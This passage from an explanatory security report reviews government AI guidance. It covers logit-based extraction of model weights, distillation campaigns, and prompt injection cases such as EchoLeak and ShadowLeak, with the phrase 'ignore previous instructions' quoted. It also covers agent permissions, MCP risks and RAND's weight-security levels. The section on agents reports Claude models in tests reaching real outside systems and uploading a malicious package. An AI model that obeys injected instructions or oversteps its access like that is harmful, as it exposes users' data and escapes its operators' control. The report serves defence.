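where W is the output matrix and h is the hidden vector. The number of entries in h is the model's hidden width, and it is usually much smaller than the vocabulary. Meta's LLaMA 65B, for example, has 32,000 tokens but a hidden width of only 8,192.

A toy model has a vocabulary of five words and a hidden width of two. Three prompts produce the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (4, 3). The weights for "valve" are (2, 1), so its score after the first prompt is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. The same calculation gives the other scores.

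| Word | Secret row of W | Score, prompt 1 | Score, prompt 2 | Score, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bolt | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| nut | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| pump | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| valve | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| wire | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 1 |

An attacker who sees only the scores will notice that the third column is the sum of the first two. Another prompt might give twice the first column minus the second, but every new column will be some mixture of those two, because every hidden vector is a mixture of (1, 2) and (3, 1). From this the attacker can conclude that the hidden width is two. With a real model, the attacker collects lists of scores until each new list is a mixture of earlier ones. For a model with a hidden width of 2,048, this takes slightly more than 2,048 lists.

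The attacker can also learn a lot about the matrix. In the first two score columns, "bolt" has the pair (1, 3), "nut" has (2, 1) and "pump" has (3, 4). Each pair is the word's secret row (a, b) turned into (a + 2b, 3a + b). This change preserves relationships between the words. For example, the row for "pump" is still the sum of the rows for "bolt" and "nut".

In general, the attacker gets W × G, where G is an unknown square matrix. The scores alone can't reveal G, because a model with the matrix W × G and suitably adjusted hidden vectors would give exactly the same scores:

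(W × G) × (G⁻¹ × h) = W × h

Mathematicians would say that the attacker has recovered W "up to a linear transformation".

### The attack on OpenAI's models

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that this works on commercial models. The APIs they studied did not return every score. OpenAI's API gave the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, which are closely related to their scores. Its logit bias setting also let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers combined these two features to work out the scores for the whole vocabulary, a few tokens at a time.

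With OpenAI's permission, they tried the attack on five of its models.

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

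OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. The researchers recovered the full output matrix only for ada and babbage and then deleted the data.

The output matrix is a small part of a large model, with about 262 million weights in LLaMA 65B, or 0.4 percent of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the deeper layers and no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. But a model's width is a clue to its total size, which companies often keep secret. Nobody had stolen any precise information about a deployed language model of this kind before. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) reports that other researchers have found ways to steal a model's decoding algorithm, its method for choosing each token from the probabilities.

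OpenAI and Google, whose PaLM-2 model was also vulnerable, changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers had suggested removing logit bias, replacing it with a list of banned tokens, or refusing any request that uses logit bias and log-probabilities together. Refusing these requests would make the attack about ten times more expensive, but an attacker could still work out the scores by changing the bias and watching which token the model outputs.

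These restrictions make the API less useful to some developers, who use logit bias to keep a model's output within a fixed format. But most people who use a chatbot never see log-probabilities, so a provider can withhold them without making the answers worse. The agencies' advice on minimal data fits this kind of case best.

### Why distillation is harder to prevent

In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong model, called the teacher, and trains a weaker one, the student, on the answers. The student's weights will differ from the teacher's, but it can acquire many of the same skills. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. When someone distils another company's model without permission, the result depends partly on how many answers they can collect and how much computing power they have for training, according to the Frontier Model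 Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

The most valuable answers include the teacher's step-by-step reasoning, because a student trained on the working for engineering problems can learn a method rather than only the final answers. Providers can also return less data by hiding some of this reasoning, but copiers can ask for it in other ways. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek gave Anthropic's model Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind it.

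Providers can't hide the answers, because customers pay for them. A provider could shorten its explanations for everyone, but honest customers would then get a worse service, and copiers could still train on what remained.

### What the September 2026 advisory alleges

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models. According to the agencies' advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the companies extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, starting by late 2024.

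The agencies describe several routes to the models:

- The companies sent requests through the developers' own APIs and through cloud providers that offer the same models.
- They used aggregators, services that give access to many developers' models through one API. These automatically obscured information about who was sending each request.
- They used "transfer stations", a grey market of proxies that pass on requests from places where the American companies don't offer their models. These resell access at a fraction of the official price, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).
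- They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

If a provider blocked one route, software automatically switched to another.

Anthropic had published more exact figures in February. It counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Google reported an attack using 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare.

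The evidence of extensive copying is fairly strong, but outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But Anthropic competes with these companies, and it uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on AI chips. The advisory is not fully independent of such reports, because it cites the industry's disclosures about proxy networks.

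The agencies' strongest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of how the six companies develop AI. The number of exchanges can't establish this, because it doesn't show how much the student models improved. The agencies also write that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but SecureWorld notes that they present no direct evidence that the state directed the campaigns.

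Some of the advisory's dates are also wrong. The NSA, CISA and FBI list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025. DeepSeek may have used the two models' answers to train later versions, but the advisory does not say so.

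### How the companies and others replied

None of the six companies immediately responded to requests for comment on the advisory, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*. In July, Moonshot employee Randy Xia had answered a similar accusation from the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, who said the company had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build its own Kimi K3. Xia replied that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a Guinness world record. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported the exchange in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*.

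Xia's timeline makes it very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's answers. It doesn't rule out a smaller role, because a developer can add new data in the last stage of training. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, so two weeks would be enough to collect a lot of data.

Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that independent researchers also pointed to a lack of evidence for the July accusation, and that some credited K3's technical innovations. The September advisory is more detailed than the earlier accusations, but it still gives outsiders no way to measure what Fable contributed to K3.

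China's foreign ministry urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed the country's progress to self-reliance, according to Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. The commerce ministry called the claims groundless, described distillation as a common practice that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, written for the state-run *Global Times*. When asked about Kimi K3, the ministry had already flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that the practice was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

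The ministry is right that distillation is common, and the three agencies accept that it has legitimate uses. The agencies object to using it on a competitor's model in breach of the terms of use. American AI companies are in an awkward position because artists, authors and news organizations are suing them for allegedly training on copyrighted work without permission, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes.

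### Why limits on each account fail

Authentication lets a provider identify which account sent a request, so the provider can block people without accounts and close accounts that break the rules. But someone trying to copy the model can pass this check with a valid account. A rate limit caps how many requests each account can send in a given time, which works well against someone who has only one account.

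If a provider allows 1,000 requests a day per account, a single account would need about 44 years to make 16 million requests. But 24,000 accounts could do it in two weeks by sending 50 requests a day each, no more than a busy office worker might send. Lowering the limit to ten a day would stop many honest customers from doing their work, and the copiers would still finish in a little over two months.

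The accounts that Anthropic found averaged about 700 exchanges each over the campaigns. Closing them one at a time achieves little because the proxy services open new ones. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

Providers therefore have to compare accounts with each other. Anthropic noticed that some of DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. It also looks for prompts that recur with small variations. A single request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst is ordinary, but tens of thousands of versions of it from hundreds of accounts suggest that somebody is collecting training data.

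This kind of monitoring has drawbacks. Carlini and colleagues considered a limit on the total number of queries from all users, but warned that counting them together could create significant privacy risks. They also cited other researchers' work showing that attackers can often defeat systems that detect malicious queries.

In the 2024 guidance, the NSA and its partners give operators sound advice to watch for "high frequency or repetitive inputs", but they do not tell operators to compare accounts. If a monitoring program checks each account separately, a copying campaign spread across enough accounts will look neither frequent nor repetitive.

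### What the agencies recommend

The NSA, CISA and FBI ask American AI companies to take three immediate actions, the first of which is to improve detection. They want providers to look for suspicious prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour, such as a personal subscription that handles as much work as a whole company or a new account that immediately reaches its maximum usage. They also want providers to compare timing and behaviour across groups of accounts, and to use standard measures from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. SecureWorld lists these measures as rate limits, access controls, red-teaming and output obfuscation, which means deliberately making output less precise or less revealing.

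The second action is for a provider to "subtly alter responses" when it suspects distillation. The model might reason less deeply, reach the right answer by a different route or change its style, making its answers less useful as training data. The provider would not tell the customer, because a copier who knew would switch to another account. The agencies make an exception for safety researchers and outside evaluators, whom the provider should tell.

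Secretly giving worse answers to suspected copiers is the most questionable recommendation. Large companies and people who run benchmarks also send huge numbers of similar requests, so a provider will sometimes suspect the wrong customer. That customer would get worse answers without knowing it and might rely on them for important work. The practice may not stay secret either, since the agencies report that the Chinese companies already test the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures. Asking a suspected customer for proof of identity before changing anything would be safer, although it would give a copier some warning.

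The third action is for model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators to share information about suspicious activity. Sharing would help because a campaign spread over four companies may look small to each of them. But the companies compete, and the advisory does not settle who would organize the sharing or what legal protection participants would have, as SecureWorld points out. Anthropic says it already shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities.

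### Model inversion is a different risk

Deploying AI Systems Securely blurs the distinction between stealing a model's weights and reconstructing information about its training data. Its advice to return minimal data appears under the heading "Protect model weights", as an example of how to make weights harder to steal. But the stated purpose is "to inhibit model inversion", a term the guidance doesn't define. In model inversion, an attacker uses a model's output to reconstruct information about its training data, which threatens the people or documents in that data.

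Suppose a face recognition system returns a name and an exact confidence score for every picture. An attacker could keep adjusting an image to raise the score for one employee, until it starts to resemble the photographs of that employee in the training data. If the system returned only a name, the attacker would have much less information to guide the changes. The agencies' advice is therefore useful against inversion, which reveals training data, as well as against the attack on OpenAI's models, which reveals weights.

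Hiding the scores makes no difference when a language model has memorised a passage and repeats it word for word, as ChatGPT did in the 2023 case described earlier, because the answer itself contains the private information. An organization has to keep sensitive material out of the training data or block it in the output instead.

The guidance's wording could mislead readers in two ways. A hospital worried about patient records may skip a measure because the guidance lists it under protecting model weights. A company protecting a valuable model may return very little data through its API and believe that nobody can copy the model, although distillation needs only the model's answers.

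### What matters when the weights are public

Extraction hardly matters for an organization that runs an unmodified open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights instead of reconstructing them, and can distil the model from their own copy. Limits on the organization's API also can't protect the developer's original training data, because an attacker can query a private copy as often as they like.

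An open-weight model may have been distilled from another model. The Frontier Model Forum warns that distillation may copy a model's abilities without its safety measures. An organization should therefore test whether a downloaded model refuses harmful requests, even if it answers ordinary questions as well as a more carefully protected model.

Fine-tuning a model changes the risks because the new weights are not public. If the helicopter repair company fine-tunes its model on the maintenance manuals, it should stop the API from returning log-probabilities unless one of its programs needs them. Carlini and colleagues suggest that an attacker could learn something about the fine-tuning by checking whether the last layer has changed, which is easier when the original weights are public. Distillation becomes a serious concern mainly if a company sells outsiders access to a fine-tuned model that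 competitors would want to copy.

The helicopter company has more reason to worry about its 40,000 pages of manuals. Someone who got hold of a technician's account could ask question after question and save the pages the system returned. Those pages come from the search index, not the model, so this is neither extraction nor inversion.

Limits on each account work much better here than they do for Anthropic. The company creates every account itself, so an attacker can't open thousands of new ones. If each technician could see at most 100 pages a day, copying all the manuals through a single account would take at least 400 days, and the permission checks would block that account from most of them anyway. The company also knows roughly how many questions a technician normally asks, so its monitoring program could raise an alert on the first day an account sent three times as many.

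## Prompt injection and the permissions of AI agents

In prompt injection, text in a model's input makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. The attack is called indirect if the attacker never uses the system. If the helicopter company's AI system also reads email or web pages, someone who wants the company's manuals can write something and wait for the system to read it, without needing a technician's account. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a job applicant who could hide a sentence in a CV telling a recruiter's AI system to approve the candidate for interview.

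The NSA and its partners mention prompt injection once in the 2024 guidance, as an example in brackets. To reduce the risk, they recommend "validation and sanitization protocols for all input data", which means checking that input has the expected form, such as a date in a date field, and removing or neutralising any dangerous parts. The agencies list this measure under API security, so a hurried reader might apply it only to the questions users type and not to the documents the system fetches.

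### EchoLeak

In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's data. Copilot, an assistant in Outlook, Teams and other office programs, can search the emails and files its user can open. Aim named the flaw "EchoLeak" (CVE-2025-32711).

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack worked. The attacker sends an employee an email that looks like ordinary business but contains instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, its search retrieves the email along with internal documents. The model follows the instructions and puts confidential details from those documents into a web address in its answer. The employee's program then automatically contacts that address to load a picture, which sends the details to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

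EchoLeak got past three defences that Microsoft had against this kind of attack. Microsoft used a filter to detect injected instructions, removed outside links from Copilot's answers and restricted the sites from which images could load.

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January and published the details only after Microsoft dealt with it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025. The company said nobody had exploited the flaw and customers did not need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US vulnerability database rated it 7.5, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports.

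Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which prompt injection was "weaponized" to take data from an AI product in use. Only researchers are known to have carried out the attack, so the case shows that it worked but doesn't establish that it harmed anyone. Customers would have found it hard to check whether they had been attacked, because a victim would have seen at most a broken image.

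Copilot is a hosted service, so its customers are outside the stated scope of the 2024 guidance. But a company that built a similar assistant on its own servers could have the same weakness, and it would have to find and fix the flaw itself.

Researchers demonstrated a related attack, ShadowLeak, on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent connected to a Gmail account. Hidden instructions in an email made the agent look for sensitive messages and send their contents to an outside address. The attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests. The agent sent the data from the service's computers, so the victim's company might have seen no trace of it. An allow list for outgoing traffic protects a company's own model server, but it can't block a connection that never crosses the company's network.

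### Why databases can separate commands from data

Validation and sanitization have worked well against an older attack, SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. When a website looks up a customer by surname, a badly written program pastes whatever the visitor types into the text of the command. A visitor who types part of a command instead of a surname may get the database to carry it out.

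Programmers can neutralise the few characters that have a special meaning in SQL, but a parameterised query is more reliable. The program first sends the command with a gap for the surname, then sends the surname separately. The command is already fixed, so the database treats anything in the gap as a surname. If a visitor types "delete all customers", the database looks for a customer with that surname and finds none.

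A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, with no such gap between them, and predicts what comes next. A developer can put labels around the email, and the model can be trained to ignore instructions inside them. This helps, but the labels are also tokens, and nothing forces the model to treat the text inside them differently.

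Ordinary language also has no short list of dangerous characters to remove. A filter can block the phrase "ignore previous instructions", but there are endless ways to say the same thing. Some harmful instructions are also normal sentences. "Please send the latest drawings to this address" may be a customer's legitimate request to an employee, and a filter that blocked the harmful version would block the customer's request too.

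In an NCSC-UK post published on 8 December 2025, technical director David C warns that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is. He describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that has more privileges than an attacker and can be tricked into using them on the attacker's behalf. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but they can't make a language model immune to confusion, so they should reduce both the chance of a successful attack and the damage it could do. If an organization can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

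The NCSC post also warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. It recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool use, because attackers usually need several tries and the failed attempts can reveal an attack.

The 2024 guidance is consistent with this view, since the agencies say only that sanitization reduces the risk. But they should have offered another measure specifically against prompt injection, because without one, a deploying organization could install a filter and believe it had dealt with the problem.

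### How often attacks still succeed

Newer models resist prompt injection much better than older ones. According to figures OpenAI published on 7 October 2026, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 percent of direct attacks but only 97.13 percent of indirect ones, which matter more for an assistant that reads strangers' documents (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5, released in July, made its largest safety gains over the previous model in resisting prompt injection. The Decoder and VentureBeat give results for that model and its predecessor.

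| Test | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's indirect injection test | GPT-6 Sol | 2.87% |
| Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark, after 15 attempts | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark, after 15 attempts | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Anthropic's browser agent test, 129 scenarios | Claude Opus 5 | 0% |
| Anthropic's browser agent test, with safeguards | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% |
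| Anthropic's browser agent test, without safeguards | Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% |

These figures can't show which company's model is safest, because the attacks differ from test to test. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI tested an earlier model, GPT-5.5, only against attacks the company already knew, while Anthropic used an attacker that adapts.

Opus 5's result of zero is impressive, but 129 scenarios is a small sample. By the rule of three, used earlier for backdoor tests, a system with a failure rate as high as about 2.3 percent could still show no failures in 129 independent tests. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

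An attacker can also keep trying, since sending 100 emails costs almost nothing. In an earlier Gray Swan test, a single strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time, but the rate rose to 33.6 percent with ten attempts and 63 percent with 100, as The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports. If every attempt had been an independent 4.7 percent chance, the rate with 100 would have been above 99 percent, so some targets seem to have been much harder than others.

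The gap between 31.5 and 0.5 percent may matter most to a deploying organization. It comes from safeguards that Anthropic adds around the model. An organization that downloads an open-weight model doesn't get a vendor's safeguards and has to add its own. All the models in the table are commercial, so their scores are weak evidence of how a downloaded model would behave.

Results for complete products have been worse. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) describes a review of 100 AI agents already in use, of which only 11 percent withstood a single hostile document. Agents that write code or operate a computer were the most exposed. The review came out in June, before Opus 5, but newer models have not solved the problem. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports that the company's attacks succeeded against leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, in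 realistic office tasks. PromptArmor sells security services and so has an interest in finding such weaknesses, but it counts an attack as successful only if it achieved something concrete, such as extracting data.

### Limiting what a deceived model can do

Some attacks will succeed, so the designer has to decide what the model will be able to do when one does. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison (2025) attributes data leaks of this kind to a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. EchoLeak needed all three. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft, even if the model still follows the attacker's instructions.

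Suppose the helicopter company's contracts manager receives 80 emails a day and uses an AI assistant that reads the mailbox and writes replies. An unknown supplier sends an email with hidden instructions to find the company's latest bid and send it to an outside address.

If the assistant has permission to send email, it can find the bid and send it within seconds. The message leaves from the manager's real account, so controls designed to keep strangers out of employees' accounts do not flag it. The manager may not find out until a competitor offers a slightly lower price.

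If the assistant can't send email, the deceived model can only copy the bid into a draft or a summary that the manager will see. This is much safer but not enough, because Copilot couldn't send email by itself either. The company should also display the assistant's answers as plain text, so that no program loads a picture or opens a link from them. It should limit the server's outgoing connections with an allow list. The attacker could still put a lie in the summary, such as a new bank account number for a familiar supplier, so the manager has to confirm changes like that by phone.

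If the company decides that an assistant that can't send anything saves too little time, it could let the assistant prepare messages and require the manager to approve each one. For a manager who sends 15 replies a day and spends 20 seconds checking each, this takes five minutes a day. The approval screen has to show the actual recipient, text and attachments rather than the model's description of them, because a prompt injection could make that description false.

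Approval works only if people keep reading what they approve. If the manager also had to confirm every search and opened file, they would soon click "yes" without reading. It is better to require approval only for actions that are harmful or hard to undo, such as sending data outside the company or deleting records.

A stricter design separates the untrusted emails from the sensitive data. One model reads emails from outsiders but has no tools and can't see the rest of the mailbox. It fills in a short form with the sender, a requested date and one of ten permitted topics. A second model, which can search the company's files, sees the completed form instead of the emails. Ordinary software checks each field, so the 2024 guidance's advice on validation works well here. An attacker might get the wrong date into the form but couldn't fit instructions into a date field.

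However, the second model can't answer detailed questions about the email. Reddy and Gujral describe a similar limitation at Microsoft, which reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts. Copilot may then miss information that its user needs.

The NCSC post's rule for such decisions is that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A company wouldn't let an unknown supplier search its bids, so a model reading the supplier's email shouldn't be able to search them either. The rule came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista.

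### What the April 2026 guidance changes

The NSA and five other agencies applied much of this thinking to AI agents in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published on 30 April 2026. The Directorate is the parent body of the Australian Cyber Security Centre. The agencies still recommend filters and input checks but write that these can only "partially mitigate" many common risks. They sort the risks of agents into five groups and give examples of each.

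| Risk group | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs | An attacker takes over a minor tool and uses a purchasing agent's access to change contracts and approve payments |
| Design and configuration | Poor setup leaves openings | A support system checks permissions only at start-up, so it keeps relying on an approval that is out of date |
| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a harmful way | An agent told to maximise uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
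| Structural | Errors spread between connected agents and tools | One agent invents a fact and the next ones treat it as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell what caused an action | Several agents handle a payment that turns out to be wrong, and the logs don't show which one made the mistake |

The biggest change from 2024 is that the agencies treat the agent much like an employee, to whom an organization grants access. In the 2024 guidance, they apply least privilege mainly to people and programs that access the AI system. In the new guide, they also apply it to what the system itself can access. Their example of an overly broad permission is an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions its task requires, preferably for a limited time. It should not be able to change its own privileges or write to the logs that record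 its actions.

High-impact actions should also require human approval in advance. The agencies say that designers or operators must decide which actions need approval, because an agent that decided this could exempt itself. They want organizations to give an agent little autonomy at first and increase it gradually, with a way to reverse its actions.

An AI agent's own behaviour can cause harm without an attacker. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models got into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic found that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing and that they had acted recklessly, but it found no goals beyond the assigned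 task and thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The 2024 guidance hints at this danger only in its call to manage risks "to and from the AI system".

### Connecting models to tools

Many developers connect agents to calendars, databases and code repositories through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common message format that Anthropic released in November 2024. A developer can write one connector, called an MCP server, for a tool, and many assistants can then use it. On 20 May 2026, the NSA (2026) released a paper on the protocol's security.

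NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns that MCP has spread faster than its security has developed. The protocol leaves authorization optional, and many connectors require no login, much like the exposed Ray and Ollama servers described earlier. User approval is also weak, because after a user approves a harmless tool, its operator may change what it can do, often without needing the user's approval again.

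Two of the NSA's examples show how permissions can combine to expose private data. In one, users gave a GitHub connector blanket access to act for them, so a malicious or compromised tool could read their private code and publish it in a public project. In the other, researchers connected an assistant to both a trusted WhatsApp tool and a malicious tool. The malicious tool's description got the assistant to expose the user's messages. The WhatsApp tool was working as intended, so a company that checked only that tool would have found nothing wrong.

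The NSA recommends sorting tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle and keeping the groups separate. At the helicopter company, an assistant with access to the maintenance manuals should not also use a public weather tool. Connectors for private data should run on the company's own machines, and each tool should run in a sandbox with only the access it needs. Staff should keep an inventory of the connectors and scan the network for any installed without permission.

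The NSA also wants organizations to treat every tool's output as untrusted, even if they have vetted the tool. This is a useful addition to the 2024 advice on inputs, because one tool's output becomes the model's next input. The NSA recommends filtering outgoing connections, but it warns that security products that inspect MCP messages are still immature, so an organization can't rely on buying one.

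### Should agents do only low-risk work?

In its most restrictive sentence, the April guide tells organizations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this would rule out the contracts manager's assistant, since almost any manager's mailbox contains something sensitive. It would also rule out many of the uses companies most want agents for.

Tech Times reports that companies are already giving agents access to email, internal documents and code. The NSA's paper on MCP describes products in finance and law, and mentions agents that query health records. Three weeks after joining the advice to avoid sensitive tasks, the agency offered recommendations for "high-stakes or production environments". Even the April guide begins by noting that agents increasingly support critical work in defence and infrastructure. Some of its measures, such as having several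 agents and a person approve a high-stakes action, would be unnecessary if every organization kept to low-risk tasks.

There is also a security argument for using agents more widely. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) wrote on 24 July that agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for cyber defenders, who often have to work with sensitive systems. It advised organizations to begin with lower-risk uses "before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope". This is softer than "only", although the Directorate still referred readers to the April guide. The Canadian edition, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), came out the same week and kept the stricter sentence. In advice republished by New Business, NCSC-UK calls the approach "cautious but practical" and tells organizations to start small and plan for failure.

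Many companies have accepted the risk of using agents, but that doesn't show the risk is small. If only 11 percent of the agents in a review could withstand one hostile document, caution was justified in June. The better results since then come mainly from a few commercial models with safeguards around them, and an agent that does well on tests can still make a serious mistake by itself.

The rule is still too blunt, because it depends on how sensitive a task is and not on how an attacker could reach the agent. Suppose the helicopter company builds an agent that reads the maintenance manuals and prepares orders for spare parts. The manuals are sensitive, but outsiders can't add text to them, the agent has no internet connection and a person approves each order. An assistant that reads strangers' emails and can reply without approval is more dangerous, even if its task is only to arrange meetings.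 A company that follows the April guide should therefore judge the risk of a task by everything the agent can read and do, including what the task doesn't require.

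## Keeping model weights from being stolen

Someone who copies a model's weights gets the whole model and can run it without the owner's fees, limits or monitoring. Distillation gives a rival only an imitation, which the rival must pay to train. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research institute RAND, cites estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief could run a stolen model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

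The NSA and its partners spread their advice on this danger over several parts of the 2024 guidance. They want organizations to:

- restrict access to the weights to a few privileged users, under two-person control
- encrypt the weights on disk and keep the keys in a hardware security module (HSM)
- harden the interfaces through which people and programs reach the weights
- store the weights in a protected vault, in a "highly restricted zone" (a separate part of the network with stricter rules) or using an HSM
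- switch off hardware connections that nobody needs, such as wireless
- protect the hardware against side channels, which are leaks through a machine's power use, timing or radiation.

The agencies don't say which attackers these measures would stop. RAND published a scale for judging this in May 2024, a month after the guidance came out.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts from governments, security companies and AI developers, and reviewed published evidence. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups. Some are familiar, such as guessing passwords or finding a forgotten second copy. Others include bribery, armed break-ins and a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Attackers have used most of the 38 against real organizations.

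The researchers then defined five classes of attacker by staff, time and money. For each class and each route of attack, experts estimated the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with basic security. For bribery, the estimate was at most 20 percent for an amateur, 60 to 80 percent for a crime syndicate and over 80 percent for a leading state's top-priority operation. RAND generally assigned each defence to the lowest security level at which attackers could use the route it blocks. Each level also includes all the defences from the levels below it.

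| Level | Attackers it should stop | Size of the operation | Examples of added protection for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Basic encryption and a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | A few central copies that even authorized users can't read directly |
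| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading states | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Physically separate storage and hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | A completely isolated network or special tamper-proof devices |

The levels are based on informed opinion, because nobody can test a data centre against a billion-dollar spying operation. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but were deeply divided about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state.

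The measures in the 2024 guidance are scattered across this scale.

| Measure in the 2024 guidance | Closest RAND level | Where RAND is stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption with protected keys | SL1 to SL2 | At SL5, nobody can recover a lost key |
| Two-person control | SL3 | At most 20 people can make copies |
| Hardened interfaces | SL3 | Even trusted researchers can't freely read the weights |
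| Isolated storage | SL3 to SL4 | Outgoing data has a fixed yearly limit |
| Disabled hardware connections | SL4 | At SL5, staff physically remove or disable the parts |
| Side-channel protection | SL4 to SL5 | At SL5, running times must not depend on the weights |

An organization could carry out every measure in this table and still fall short of SL3. The agencies recommend monitoring user behaviour to catch insiders, but RAND also calls for background checks, guarded or locked data centres, routine sweeps for hidden devices and two independent layers of defence. It warns that extra protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere. Overall, the agencies' measures are probably closest to SL2, with some from higher levels.

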